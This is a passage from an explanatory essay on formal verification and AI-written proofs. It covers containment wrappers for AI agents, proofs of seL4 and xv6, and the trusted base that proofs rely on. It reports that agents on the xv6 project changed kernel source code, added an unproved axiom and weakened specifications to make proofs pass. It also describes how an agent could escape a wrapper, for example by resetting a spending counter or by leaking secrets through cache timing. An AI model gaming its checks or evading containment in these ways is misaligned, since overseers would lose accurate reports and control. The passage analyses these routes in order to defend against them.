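Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines that represents an agent's work as a graph of steps. They gave it an interface with four kinds of action and a policy with three rules. The agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, may call only tools on a list, and must stop after a fixed number of steps.

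Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. The researchers did four runs on two agent programs, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny verified each path through a program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, and each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny also translated the verified framework into Python. When the researchers sent this version both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. Unlike VeriPhy, the method relies on a compiler that has not been proved correct for the translation.

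The speed is encouraging, but PocketFlow is tiny and the three rules are simple. Moon and Varshney say they still have to find out whether the method works for frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

Even simple rules need careful reading. In the theorem, the rule about files requires the path to *start with* the workspace folder. If the software compares plain text, `/workspace/../secrets/key` passes, even though the two dots lead out of the folder. Anyone who relies on the theorem should check that the software resolves such paths before comparing them.

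### The rule that was true of an empty list

When an AI writes a specification, it may describe whatever the code already does, which makes the proof worthless. Moon and Varshney tried to prevent this by hiding the code from the AI while it wrote the safety property. For comparison, they also ran it with the code visible.

Every specification had to pass three automatic checks before the final proof:

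- Dafny must be able to read it and find no type errors.
- If one removes the substance of the proof, verification must fail.
- If one adds a plausible mistake to the proof, verification must fail.

The second agent program keeps a list of the documents it has read, and it should read only permitted ones. The researchers' specification template had no such list, only `tool_calls`, with a rule that every entry must be an allowed tool. When the AI couldn't see the code, it used `tool_calls` to stand for the documents read, so the rule restricted which documents the agent could read. When the AI could see the code, it treated documents as distinct from tools and left `tool_calls` empty, so the rule didn't restrict what the agent read.

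This made the rule vacuous, because it had no entries to check and the agent could have read any document without breaking it. The specification still passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. The checks had tested whether the proof depended on the other parts of the specification, but not whether this rule could block anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list mentioned in a rule can contain something. A human reviewer could ask for an example of a forbidden action that the rule stops.

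### AgentSpec and VeriGuard

Other wrappers check an agent's actions without a proof about the whole framework. AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun presented in 2025, is a small language for writing rules. Each rule specifies an event, conditions to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. In their tests, the checks took only milliseconds, and hand-written rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots.

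In another test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules. For the household robots, about 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazardous actions. A proof that the software enforces its rules correctly would not help with the other 29%, because no rule covered them.

In VeriGuard (Miculicich and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a description of the agent's task into a policy program, and a verifier checks this program before the agent starts. The policy program then examines each action as the agent runs. Moon and Varshney point out that the verifier checks only the generated policy, not the framework around it. If a bug in the framework let an action run before the policy program had checked it, the proof about the policy would be useless.

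AgentSpec and VeriGuard are easier to add to an existing agent, and a rule that catches most unsafe actions is worth having. For a few actions that must never happen, such as a large payment without approval, it makes sense to also prove that the framework enforces the rule.

### Complete mediation

All of these guarantees require *complete mediation*: every effect the component has on the outside world must pass through the wrapper. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity and assume it, so their theorem doesn't cover an agent that can open its own network connection, run Python code next to the wrapper or exploit a bug in the operating system. In the spending-limit example, an agent that could write to the wrapper's memory could set S back to 0 after every payment, and one that could change the computer's clock could start a new day.

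Moon and Varshney recommend running the agent in a sandbox to close off such routes. They note that the usual sandboxes are unverified, and mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel bug that allowed an ordinary program to gain full control of a machine. It was disclosed in April 2026, after going unnoticed for almost ten years.

A verified kernel could supply much of the missing guarantee. Suppose the agent runs in an seL4 compartment with only the right to send requests to the wrapper, and only the wrapper can reach the network and the payment credentials. Authority confinement then prevents the agent from ever gaining another right. HACMS used a similar arrangement to contain the camera software. Developers would still have to configure the machine to block direct memory writes by hardware such as graphics processors. If the model runs on a different computer, they must also control what that computer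 can reach.

The theorem guarantees almost nothing if the wrapper's list of actions includes a general shell command. PocketFlow's rule about tools has a similar weakness, because it checks which tool the agent calls but not what the tool then does.

### Harm through permitted actions

A wrapper can check who will receive a message but not whether the message is honest. An agent with no way to make payments can still tell its user that a fake invoice is genuine and urgent. The user may then pay it, even though the wrapper has worked exactly as specified.

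Permitted actions can also add up to something harmful. An agent with a limit of £1,000 a day can send £30,000 to a fraudster in a month. Developers can add a monthly limit, because the wrapper can record what the agent has already done, but they have to think of each rule in advance. Rules are even harder to write for an agent that reads confidential records and later works their contents into a reply to a customer. Systems such as CaMeL, which track where data came from, can block some of these leaks.

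Moon and Varshney accept these limits. They describe containment verification as a fail-safe for harms that cross a defined boundary, such as forbidden payments or deleted files. Alignment training, monitoring and statistical testing would have to deal with lies and manipulation. A sandbox would have to deal with attacks on the underlying software. This division is reasonable, but none of those other methods currently provides a comparable guarantee.

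They also argue that their guarantee, unlike one based on a model's good behaviour, does not weaken as models become more capable. That is true of the theorem, which already allows for every possible sequence of actions. It is less true of complete mediation, because a more capable agent is more likely to find a way around the wrapper. Such an agent would probably also be better at persuading people and at combining permitted actions. Developers who put a stronger model in the same wrapper should therefore re-examine the isolation underneath it and the list of actions, even though the proof hasn't changed.

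## Checking what the AI produces instead of the AI

A wrapper limits the harm an AI system can do, but it doesn't show that the system's work is good. If the work is a program, or anything else with a precise definition of correctness, one can check it without considering how the system produced it. CompCert's developers used this technique for parts of their compiler that were hard to verify directly.

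### Register allocation with three variables

One of these parts was register allocation, which assigns variables to registers. Suppose a processor has two registers, R1 and R2, and has to run this program:

```
a = input();
b = input();
c = a + b;
return b * c;
```

After the second line, the program still needs both a and b, so they must be in different registers. After the third line, it still needs b and c, so these must be in different registers too. It no longer needs a once it has computed c, so a and c can share a register. One correct answer is to put a and c in R1 and b in R2.

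A checker can verify this answer by comparing just two pairs of variables. Suppose a faulty allocator puts c in R2, where b already is. The sum then overwrites b, and for the inputs 2 and 3 the compiled program returns 5 × 5 = 25 instead of 3 × 5 = 15. The checker finds b and c in the same register and rejects the answer.

Finding a register assignment that avoids every conflict is much harder than checking one. With 100 variables and 16 registers, there are about 10¹²⁰ possible assignments, and deciding whether any of them works is NP-complete in general. Checking a proposed assignment takes at most 4,950 comparisons, one for each pair of variables.

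Compilers rely on rules of thumb to choose registers for variables, and these are hard to prove correct. In the 2009 version of CompCert, an unproved program chose the registers. A small checker, which Leroy had proved correct in Rocq, then confirmed that no two conflicting variables shared a register and that every value was in the right kind of register. If the check failed, CompCert stopped with an error.

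The list of conflicts came from a verified part of the compiler. If the allocator had supplied the list itself, it could have left out the conflict between b and c, and the checker would have accepted the wrong answer.

The checker doesn't test speed, so it would pass an allocator that gave every variable its own place in memory, even though this is much slower than using registers.

### Why the compiler itself needs no proof

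Leroy showed that an unproved compiler with a verified checker gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. Let Comp be an unproved compiler, which turns a source program S into code C or reports an error. Let Validate be a checker with a proof that

if Validate(S, C) = true, then C behaves as S allows

We can build a new compiler that runs Comp and then Validate. It outputs C if Validate returns true, and otherwise reports an error. Any C it outputs has passed Validate, so C behaves as S allows. Since a verified compiler is allowed to report errors, the new compiler counts as verified whatever Comp does, even if Comp picks instructions at random.

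Researchers call this technique translation validation. It is worthwhile if the checker is simpler to verify than the compiler. The checker has to run at every compilation, and it must reject some correct code because program equivalence is undecidable, but developers can replace Comp with a cleverer program without proving anything new. Other researchers built verified checkers for passes that reorder instructions or avoid repeated calculations. The tool that matches GCC's output to seL4's C code also uses translation validation.

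### Proof-carrying code

Few properties of programs are as easy to check as a register assignment, but whoever supplies the program can also supply a proof. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. Suppose an operating system lets users install small programs in its kernel to select network packets. The system's rule is that a program may read only bytes inside the packet. If a program reads byte i of a packet of n bytes, the system works out from the code that this is safe only if

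0 ≤ i < n

The user has to supply a proof that this always holds. The system checks the proof once and can then run the program at full speed.

The user may be malicious and may have found the proof by any method. If someone tampers with the program in transit, the system derives its conditions from the altered code and rejects it unless the proof also shows that this code obeys the rule. The guarantee covers only that rule, so the program might still select the wrong packets.

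An AI model can take the place of the untrusted user and supply code with a machine-checked proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is among the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if a model makes things up. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

### What proofs cost before AI

Most developers didn't use proofs because they took too much work. The original proof in *seL4* took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, whereas designing and writing the kernel and its specifications took two and a half person-years. Nine of the 20 person-years went into research, tools and libraries, and the team expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take only six. Kleppmann calculates that the first kernel's proof needed 23 lines and half a day's work for every line of code. For most software, bugs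 are expected to cost less than a proof would.

Changing the kernel also took a lot of work. The team could re-verify small local optimisations quickly, but adding interrupts, address spaces and ARM page tables took another one and a half to two person-years of proof work, because the whole kernel had to preserve the new invariants. Even the small change to message replies described earlier took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

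### AutoReal-Prover

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how many of seL4's theorems a small language model could prove. They trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with an explanation of what the step achieves. The model, AutoReal-Prover, writes a whole proof at once, and Isabelle accepts or rejects it. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, which GPT-4 achieved on a different selection of 340 theorems.

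Before AutoReal-Prover attempted the proofs, people had already found the invariants, stated the theorems and broken the overall argument into manageable pieces. The model was also given the definitions and lemmas relevant to each theorem. The result therefore doesn't mean that it could have done half of the work on seL4. Every theorem already had a proof, so the experiment showed nothing new about seL4 itself.

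Zhang and colleagues kept the test proofs out of their own training data, but seL4's proofs are public, so the model they started from may already have been trained on some of them. AutoReal-Prover did about as well on 451 theorems from three cryptography projects, proving 53.88%, but those proofs are public too.

### The xv6 kernel

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify a whole kernel that had no proof before. The kernel, xv6, belongs to a small Unix-like system for teaching, and its programmers did not design it with verification in mind. In several ways it was a harder target than seL4:

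| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
| Human effort | about 20 person-years | two researchers, 102 days |
| Processor cores | 1 | 8 |
| Interrupts while the kernel runs | off | mostly on |
| Lowest level the proof covers | C code | machine code |
| File system and disk driver | outside the kernel | in the kernel and the proof |
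| Proof that kernel calls finish | yes | no |

The main theorem is about what appears on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. The theorem also covers other commands, combinations of commands, and files that must survive a power cut. To prove it, the agents had to verify the program that reads the user's commands, the programs that carry them out, and the kernel.

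The theorem doesn't guarantee progress, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. The researchers point out, however, that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it responds. The proof also doesn't rule out information leaks, so one program might still learn another's secrets.

Agents running Claude Code wrote almost 1.3 million of the 1.6 million lines, and other tools generated the rest. The surviving records contain 6,058 prompts from the two researchers. At least half were 13 words or shorter, and many just told an agent to finish a particular proof. The longer ones contained design decisions. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented several computers.

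Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but bad at inventing abstractions. For example, the agents first described every file operation by its effect on the raw contents of the disk. The specifications became so long that the agents couldn't complete the proofs until the researchers made them reason about files and directories instead. The researchers also had to work out which part of the kernel controls each piece of shared data at each moment. When they gave an agent a vague goal, it could add lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. The researchers usually threw that work away and started again with a more precise goal.

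The proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, 10 in the kernel and 1 in a program that searches text. In one of the kernel bugs, a user could give a file so many names that the kernel's count of them overflowed and became negative. Deleting one of the names then crashed the system.

Repairing the proof after a change was usually quick. The theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so even a small source change moves many addresses and breaks many proofs. The researchers moved to a new version of the kernel 26 times. The typical repair took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts, and the slowest took 12.2 hours. These times aren't directly comparable with the person-year for seL4's message change, because most of the xv6 repairs only had to deal with moved addresses. Strengthening an existing specification took much longer, because many proofs depended on it and problems appeared one at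 a time.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-verification company Theorem applied AI-written proofs to a much larger body of code. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), more than 100 times the length of the xv6 proof.

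The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running open-source software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each library has one or more small test programs that pass an input to it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 MB. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions (checks that programmers write into the code).

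Nobody had to write a specification of what each library should do, because the project could build on existing test programs and "does not crash" means much the same for every library. This saved a lot of work but makes the theorems weak. An image decoder that turned every picture black would satisfy them. The theorems also don't cover functions that the test programs never call, and they apply to a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers use ARM or x86 processors, for which a compiler produces different code.

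### The product and the model's conduct

None of these proofs shows that Claude behaves well. A model could copy the user's passwords to a website while writing a correct library, and only something like a wrapper could prevent that.

One agent on the xv6 project misbehaved in a minor way. It could not prove that when the kernel creates a file, no other program can interfere with the file's record on disk. On one attempt it changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work, and on another it added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The proof had failed because of a bug in another function, which marked the records of deleted files as free too early. The researchers caught the change to the source code because the agent had no permission to alter the official version, and an automatic report listed the new axiom. Neither change affects the final theorem, since anyone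 can check which code it covers and which axioms it uses.

A program can also do harm without violating its specification. Suppose the specification of a login program requires it to accept the correct password but omits the requirement to reject all others. A model writing the program could add a secret password, and the proof would still succeed.

The method suits tasks for which someone can define a correct result. Good candidates include compilers, programs that read file formats, cryptographic routines and faster versions of existing software. It can also work for outputs other than programs. If an AI system draws up an exam timetable, a short verified checker can confirm that no student has two exams at once. No such checker exists for legal advice or for most of the decisions an agent makes while answering email.

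A wrapper is itself a product that developers can check. They could use a wrapper whose proofs Claude wrote, such as the one for PocketFlow, to contain Claude without trusting it, as long as they have checked the specification themselves.

### When a model writes its own specification

A model that writes the specification as well as the code and the proof can make its task easier by proving less. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as the PocketFlow rule about an empty list showed.

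Early in the xv6 project, each function's specification, definitions and proof were in one file. Agents often changed a specification to make the proof easier, or redefined terms so that the specification guaranteed less or even nothing. The researchers then put specifications and proofs in separate files, which made it clearer to the agents what they were allowed to change.

A weak specification for one function often causes a proof elsewhere to fail. Suppose an agent weakened the specification of the kernel's `write` call to allow it to print any text. The proof about `write` would become easier, but the proof about `echo hello world` would fail, because it relies on `write` printing the right text. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could therefore spend less time reading the specifications of individual functions and concentrate on the main theorem.

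Nothing protects the main theorem in this way, so people have to read it. For a while, the xv6 crash theorem was vacuous because it assumed the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so the kernel never had to recover anything. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They found out only when they asked whether all the remaining work was finished, expecting a yes.

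Another remedy is to take the specification from something that already exists. When a model translates a program, for example, the original can serve as the specification, as it does in CompCert. Theorem's *lf-lean* applies this idea to translation from Rocq to Lean. People define one generator that produces the specification for each task, and the AI can then complete any number of tasks without further human review. Theorem reports that this was 350 times faster than manual verification. If the model can't alter the generator, it can't weaken the specifications. But new software has no original to compare it with.

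A model can also introduce errors when it restates existing code in the language of a proof assistant. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example from Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code. Cherny had a Claude model restate a piece of Anthropic's software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus regard this as an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that a proof about the Lean version doesn't show that the software is correct. If the model misread the code, a theorem could be true of the Lean version but false of the real program. The xv6 project avoided this problem by using a simple script to copy the bytes of the compiled kernel into Rocq.

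### Whether size is still a limit

In 2009, the seL4 team considered full verification feasible for about 10,000 lines of C. At that size, writing the proof is no longer the main obstacle. AI-written proofs in mathematics are already much longer than the one for xv6. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Working largely on its own, it wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Claude could build on the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995 and on later work by mathematicians. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

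aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2

Anyone who knows Lean can quickly confirm that this is what Claude proved.

Specifications of software are rarely so short. The main xv6 theorem depends on 630 definitions (4,627 lines) and a processor model of about 21,000 lines. Together these make up less than 2% of the project, but they are almost four times as long as the kernel's code. Only about 1,600 of the lines describe what should appear on the console. Most of the others describe the hardware, so proofs about other software could reuse them.

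Proving a 10-million-line system fully correct would be a much bigger step. At xv6's ratio of 240 lines of proof per line of code, it would need 2.4 billion lines of proof. Building and checking the xv6 proof took 81 minutes on a 24-core computer, so at the same rate this one would take about 12 weeks. More computers could shorten that, but designing the abstractions and invariants would be harder to speed up. The xv6 agents did this badly, and two experts had to do it for them. The 123 libraries suggest that the limit on size has eased most for simple properties that many programs share.

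Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that once AI made proofs easy to produce, the hard part would be writing the right specification. By September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus reported that this had happened. They work for a company that sells help with specifications, but the xv6 project supports their claim. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has brought formal verification into the mainstream, but has little confidence in the label "formally verified" because people use it for so many different things.

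Kleppmann notes that writing a specification is still far quicker than writing a proof by hand. Kleppmann also suggests that AI could translate specifications into ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. That may be true for most software, but someone who reads only the translation is trusting the AI again, and a proof checker can't detect a misleading translation.

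## Listing what is still trusted, and attacking it

Even a valid proof of the right specification guarantees nothing about the real system if part of the trusted base is wrong. Klein and colleagues acknowledge in *seL4* that anyone who wants to break a proved property of the kernel would have to look among the proof's assumptions. Developers can use a list of these assumptions to decide what to test.

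*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea of a trusted base to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. It suggests looking in that base for formal models of real components (such as a processor), components that have no formal model (such as an operating system), and the tools that check the proof.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

In 2009 the proof assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct. According to the seL4 Foundation and Heiser's overview *seL4*, most of these assumptions remain:

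| Assumption | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GCC compiles the kernel correctly | Removed on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, but not on other processors |
| The assembly code (about 340 lines on Arm) is correct | Remains |
| The start-up code (about 1,200 lines) puts the kernel in a correct initial state | Remains, although the team proved an earlier version correct |
| The processor follows its official description | Remains |
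| Devices such as disk controllers never overwrite the kernel's memory | Remains |
| The kernel runs on one processor core | Remains, but work on several cores is in progress |
| Secrets don't leak through timing | Remains, but work is in progress |

Removing the compiler from the list of trusted tools meant trusting others instead. The check that GCC's output matches the C code relies partly on two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 Foundation says provide less assurance than Isabelle. The xv6 proof needs no such check because it is about the machine code itself.

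*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes Heiser's reason for not compiling seL4 with CompCert. CompCert's proof uses a different logic, and nobody can be certain that it gives C the same meaning as the seL4 proofs do. Combining two verified programs gives a verified system only if their definitions agree.

The seL4 proof treats the kernel's memory as a plain sequence of bytes, an assumption that is easy to miss. The processor looks up every address in tables that the kernel itself edits, so a mistake in these tables could make an address refer to the wrong memory. The seL4 team proved conditions that should prevent this, but they chose the conditions by hand, and the proof would still succeed if they had forgotten one.

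### Timing channels

Suppose two programs share a processor and the kernel gives them no way to communicate. One of them, T, holds a secret and is written to pass it to the other, S. The processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. To send a 1, T reads so much memory that its data push S's data out of the cache. To send a 0, T does nothing. When S next runs, it times its own reads, which are slow after a 1 and fast after a 0. Even at 100 bits per second, T could leak a 256-bit key in under three seconds. T never touches S's memory, so it breaks none of the rules that seL4 is proved to enforce.

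A kernel can prevent this by giving each program its own part of the larger caches and clearing the smaller ones when it switches programs. It must then wait until a fixed time before starting S, because clearing can take longer if T has been busy. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors tested for this lacked instructions to clear some of the relevant state, so software can't close every timing channel on them. A research processor based on RISC-V has the missing features. According to *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026), the proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks on suitable hardware was still in progress in June 2026.

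An AI agent that handles secrets could pass them to another program the same way. Running the agent on its own computer removes the shared caches, though the timing of its permitted messages could still carry information.

### What CompCert's proof leaves out

CompCert's theorem relates one mathematical representation of a program to another. Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything that lies between this theorem and a real program running on a real processor:

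| Trusted part | Errors reported |
|---|---|
| Unproved steps that read the C source text | Two, both affecting unusual programs |
| Formal definitions of C and the assembly languages | Several, including wrong lists of the registers that an operation overwrites |
| Outside code that the proved part calls, such as the program that chooses registers | None |
| Rocq's proof checker | None that affected CompCert |
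| Extraction, which turns the Rocq code into an ordinary program in the language OCaml | None that affected CompCert |
| The last steps, which expand and print the assembly instructions | Most of the errors |
| The assembler, the linker and the C library | None, though CompCert assumes that requests for memory always succeed |

Some errors in the last steps were simple, such as the printing code writing an instruction's arguments in the wrong order after the proved part had chosen the right instruction. A subtler mistake, in code that copies blocks of memory, produced wrong programs on four families of processors without any warning.

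An error in a definition can also be harmless until the compiler changes. CompCert's definitions for three processor families omitted the fact that certain operations overwrite certain registers. This caused no problems because the compiler happened not to keep anything important in those registers. But if a developer had added an optimisation that relied on them, Rocq would have accepted the proof that the optimisation was correct, and the compiler would have produced wrong code.

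Calls to outside code carry a more theoretical risk. Rocq treats an outside program as a mathematical function, which always gives the same output for the same input, but a real program can keep a counter and return something different each time. One could then prove that two calls return the same result when they actually return different ones. Monniaux and Boulmé think this is unlikely to make CompCert go wrong, but they can't rule it out.

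They point out that academics pay a lot of attention to extraction and outside calls, where nobody has found an error that matters, while ordinary systematic testing of the printing code would probably prevent more bugs. Anyone who extends CompCert also has to test it again. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) added instructions that protect pointers against tampering, and ran a large test suite because no proof shows that their definitions match the processor. Users can reduce the risk with less work by avoiding CompCert's unproved extensions. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), the developers of that control system for nuclear power stations do this strictly.

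### Errors just outside the proof

Csmith, the generator of random test programs, did find errors in earlier versions of CompCert. Six errors silently produced wrong code, and all of them were in the unproved front end. One affected this function:

```
int bar(unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

In C, `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. CompCert's code returned 0. Leroy later extended the proved part of the compiler to cover conversions between number types, which had caused errors like this one. Two other errors arose because CompCert's definition of PowerPC omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. These errors did less damage because the assembler rejected the resulting code.

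CompCert's proved middle passes had no such errors, unlike those of the other compilers, but this difference later narrowed. One of Csmith's creators tested CompCert 2.0 on a million random programs and found no errors in it, but the same tests revealed one in GCC. Another million programs, tested with CompCert 2.1, revealed no errors in CompCert, GCC or Clang. Random testing also helps improve unverified compilers, and it may eventually find as few errors in them as in a verified one.

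Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. The developers of each system had proved the hard part correct, which is the protocol that keeps the copies consistent when servers crash or messages arrive late. In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols. They found 16 bugs elsewhere, of which 11 were in the thin layer of code that connects the proved program to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications.

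Many of these bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment the software ran in. One server crashed when a request arrived in several pieces, which often happens on a network. In another system, the network could deliver an update twice, and the second copy overwrote newer data. The code responsible is typically only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for this code that automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

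AI makes it much easier to search for bugs in the parts of a system that a proof still trusts. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved in Lean that decompressing any compressed data of less than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a Claude agent attacked the program in April 2026, with the theorems removed so that the code would not look verified. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but found two bugs outside it.

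The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the unproved code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime allocates 23 bytes and then tries to read a vast amount of data into them. A 156-byte archive could trigger this. The other bug was also in unproved code, which reads the archive's table of contents. This code accepted a stated file size of several exabytes, ran out of memory and crashed.

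The cache-maintenance crash in seL4 was also in a part that the proof assumes is correct. The seL4 Foundation describes two other security fixes in the same release, version 16.0.0. On Arm processors, the kernel failed to protect one register properly when it switched between virtual machines, so one machine could overwrite a value another was using. This bug affected verified configurations too, because the proof assumes the switching code is correct. On x86 processors, in a configuration that no proof covered, a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together run their own code with the kernel's privileges.

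The cache bug was present in every earlier version of seL4, so the false assumption had been on a public list for years. Such a list helps only if someone tests the assumptions on it. The developers had begun to do this systematically, and the new release focuses on validating assumptions.

### Errors in specifications and proofs

The dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library by the company Cryspen, is more troubling because some of the errors were in the specifications and proofs. The library implements ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. The first known problem was of a familiar kind, an error in unproved code. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) recounts that in November 2025 a user found that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different Arm computers. The faulty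 code was a substitute for an instruction that some processors lack.

Symbolic Software, a security firm, then reported several more bugs. Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen on 12 February, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, that only parts of libcrux are verified, that the project documents which parts, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Bhargavan also reported that in nine years of experience with an older library, HACL*, its developers had twice found errors in their specifications, but that errors in the unproved connecting code were more common.

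Symbolic Software responded with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which uses another name for Cryspen and describes two wrong specifications and a false lemma. One specification concerns a step of ML-KEM that enlarges a small number y. For a setting d, the standard requires

3329 · y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number

A program can round a quotient by adding half the divisor to the numerator, dividing, and dropping the fraction. Here the divisor is 2ᵈ, so it should add 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is correct for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the answer should be 0, but the specification gives 1,664/2 = 832.

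The running code did the calculation correctly, so no sound checker could have accepted a proof that it matched this specification. Nobody noticed the conflict because the project had configured the verification tool to accept that part without a proof. The false lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit, and the tool accepted it because the project skipped its slow proofs by default.

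None of these three errors made libcrux produce a wrong result, so they don't contradict Bhargavan's statement about the code. They show that users could not rely on the project's table of verified modules. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, and its account conflicts with Bhargavan's statement that every change must pass verification again. But the wrong constant was in public code, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

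Later in February, Symbolic Software (2026) reported two places where the ML-DSA code departed from the standard, which Cryspen fixed in March. It also reported a false axiom about multiplication that the proofs for one kind of processor instruction relied on. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unproved code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, found the same types of failure around Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but reports that the two projects differ greatly in how well they document their proofs and how regularly they run them.

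### What these searches can't show

The fact that nobody found a bug in properly proved code is less informative than it sounds. If the checker is sound, such code can't violate its theorem, so investigators will always trace a failure to something else, such as the specification or the compiler. Comparing the same kind of component with and without a proof gives better evidence. Fonseca and colleagues did this and found that mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

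People also find bugs mainly where they look. Fonseca and colleagues left out bugs in operating systems and hardware, so their study doesn't measure how often those matter. The attack on lean-zip concentrated on crashes and memory errors, which Lean's design prevents in most code with or without a theorem. And a test can reveal a wrong answer only if someone knows the right one. The Csmith researchers could compare several compilers instead, but a mistaken requirement has no second version to compare it with.

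Still, the errors cluster enough to guide a search. Someone with a week to examine a verified system should spend most of it on the code that passes data in and out, the definitions of outside components, and the settings that control which proofs run.

### Rounding errors in network verifiers

Proofs about neural networks usually have another item in their trusted base, which is arithmetic. Many verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of each operation. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. Take a network with an input x between 0.5 and 1:

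h = max(0, x + 10¹⁶)

y = h − 10¹⁶

In exact arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.5. On a computer, x + 10¹⁶ rounds to 10¹⁶, so y is 0 for every permitted input.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues published an attack based on rounding against MIPVerify, a verifier that was supposed to give exact answers. They constructed networks that were far less robust than MIPVerify calculated, and used the same method to hide a backdoor that it missed completely. Huge parameters in a network would be easy to spot, but the researchers also showed how to disguise them. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the parameters defeated this particular attack.

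Around the same time, Jia and Rinard showed that a verifier can wrongly certify an ordinary trained network as well as a sabotaged one. They searched for images that MIPVerify could only just certify as robust, and found small changes, within the range it had certified as safe, that altered the network's label.

A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds slightly at every step. It must also account for how the deployed network does its arithmetic, because the order of addition can change the result. On a computer, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 is 1. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and many deployed networks use 16-bit numbers, which keep only two to four significant digits. A separate proof checker doesn't solve this problem if the proof it checks is about real numbers.

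### The trusted base of a wrapped agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay invoices through a wrapper, with a proof that the agent can never spend more than £1,000 a day whatever actions it chooses. The proof covers the wrapper's logic. The company still has to trust at least the following:

| Trusted item | How it could fail | How the failure would show | What can cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
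| Policy | It has no monthly limit, so a fraudster receives £1,000 every day | Every check passes, and a person has to notice the payments | Human review, helped by proofs that the policy forbids particular bad cases |
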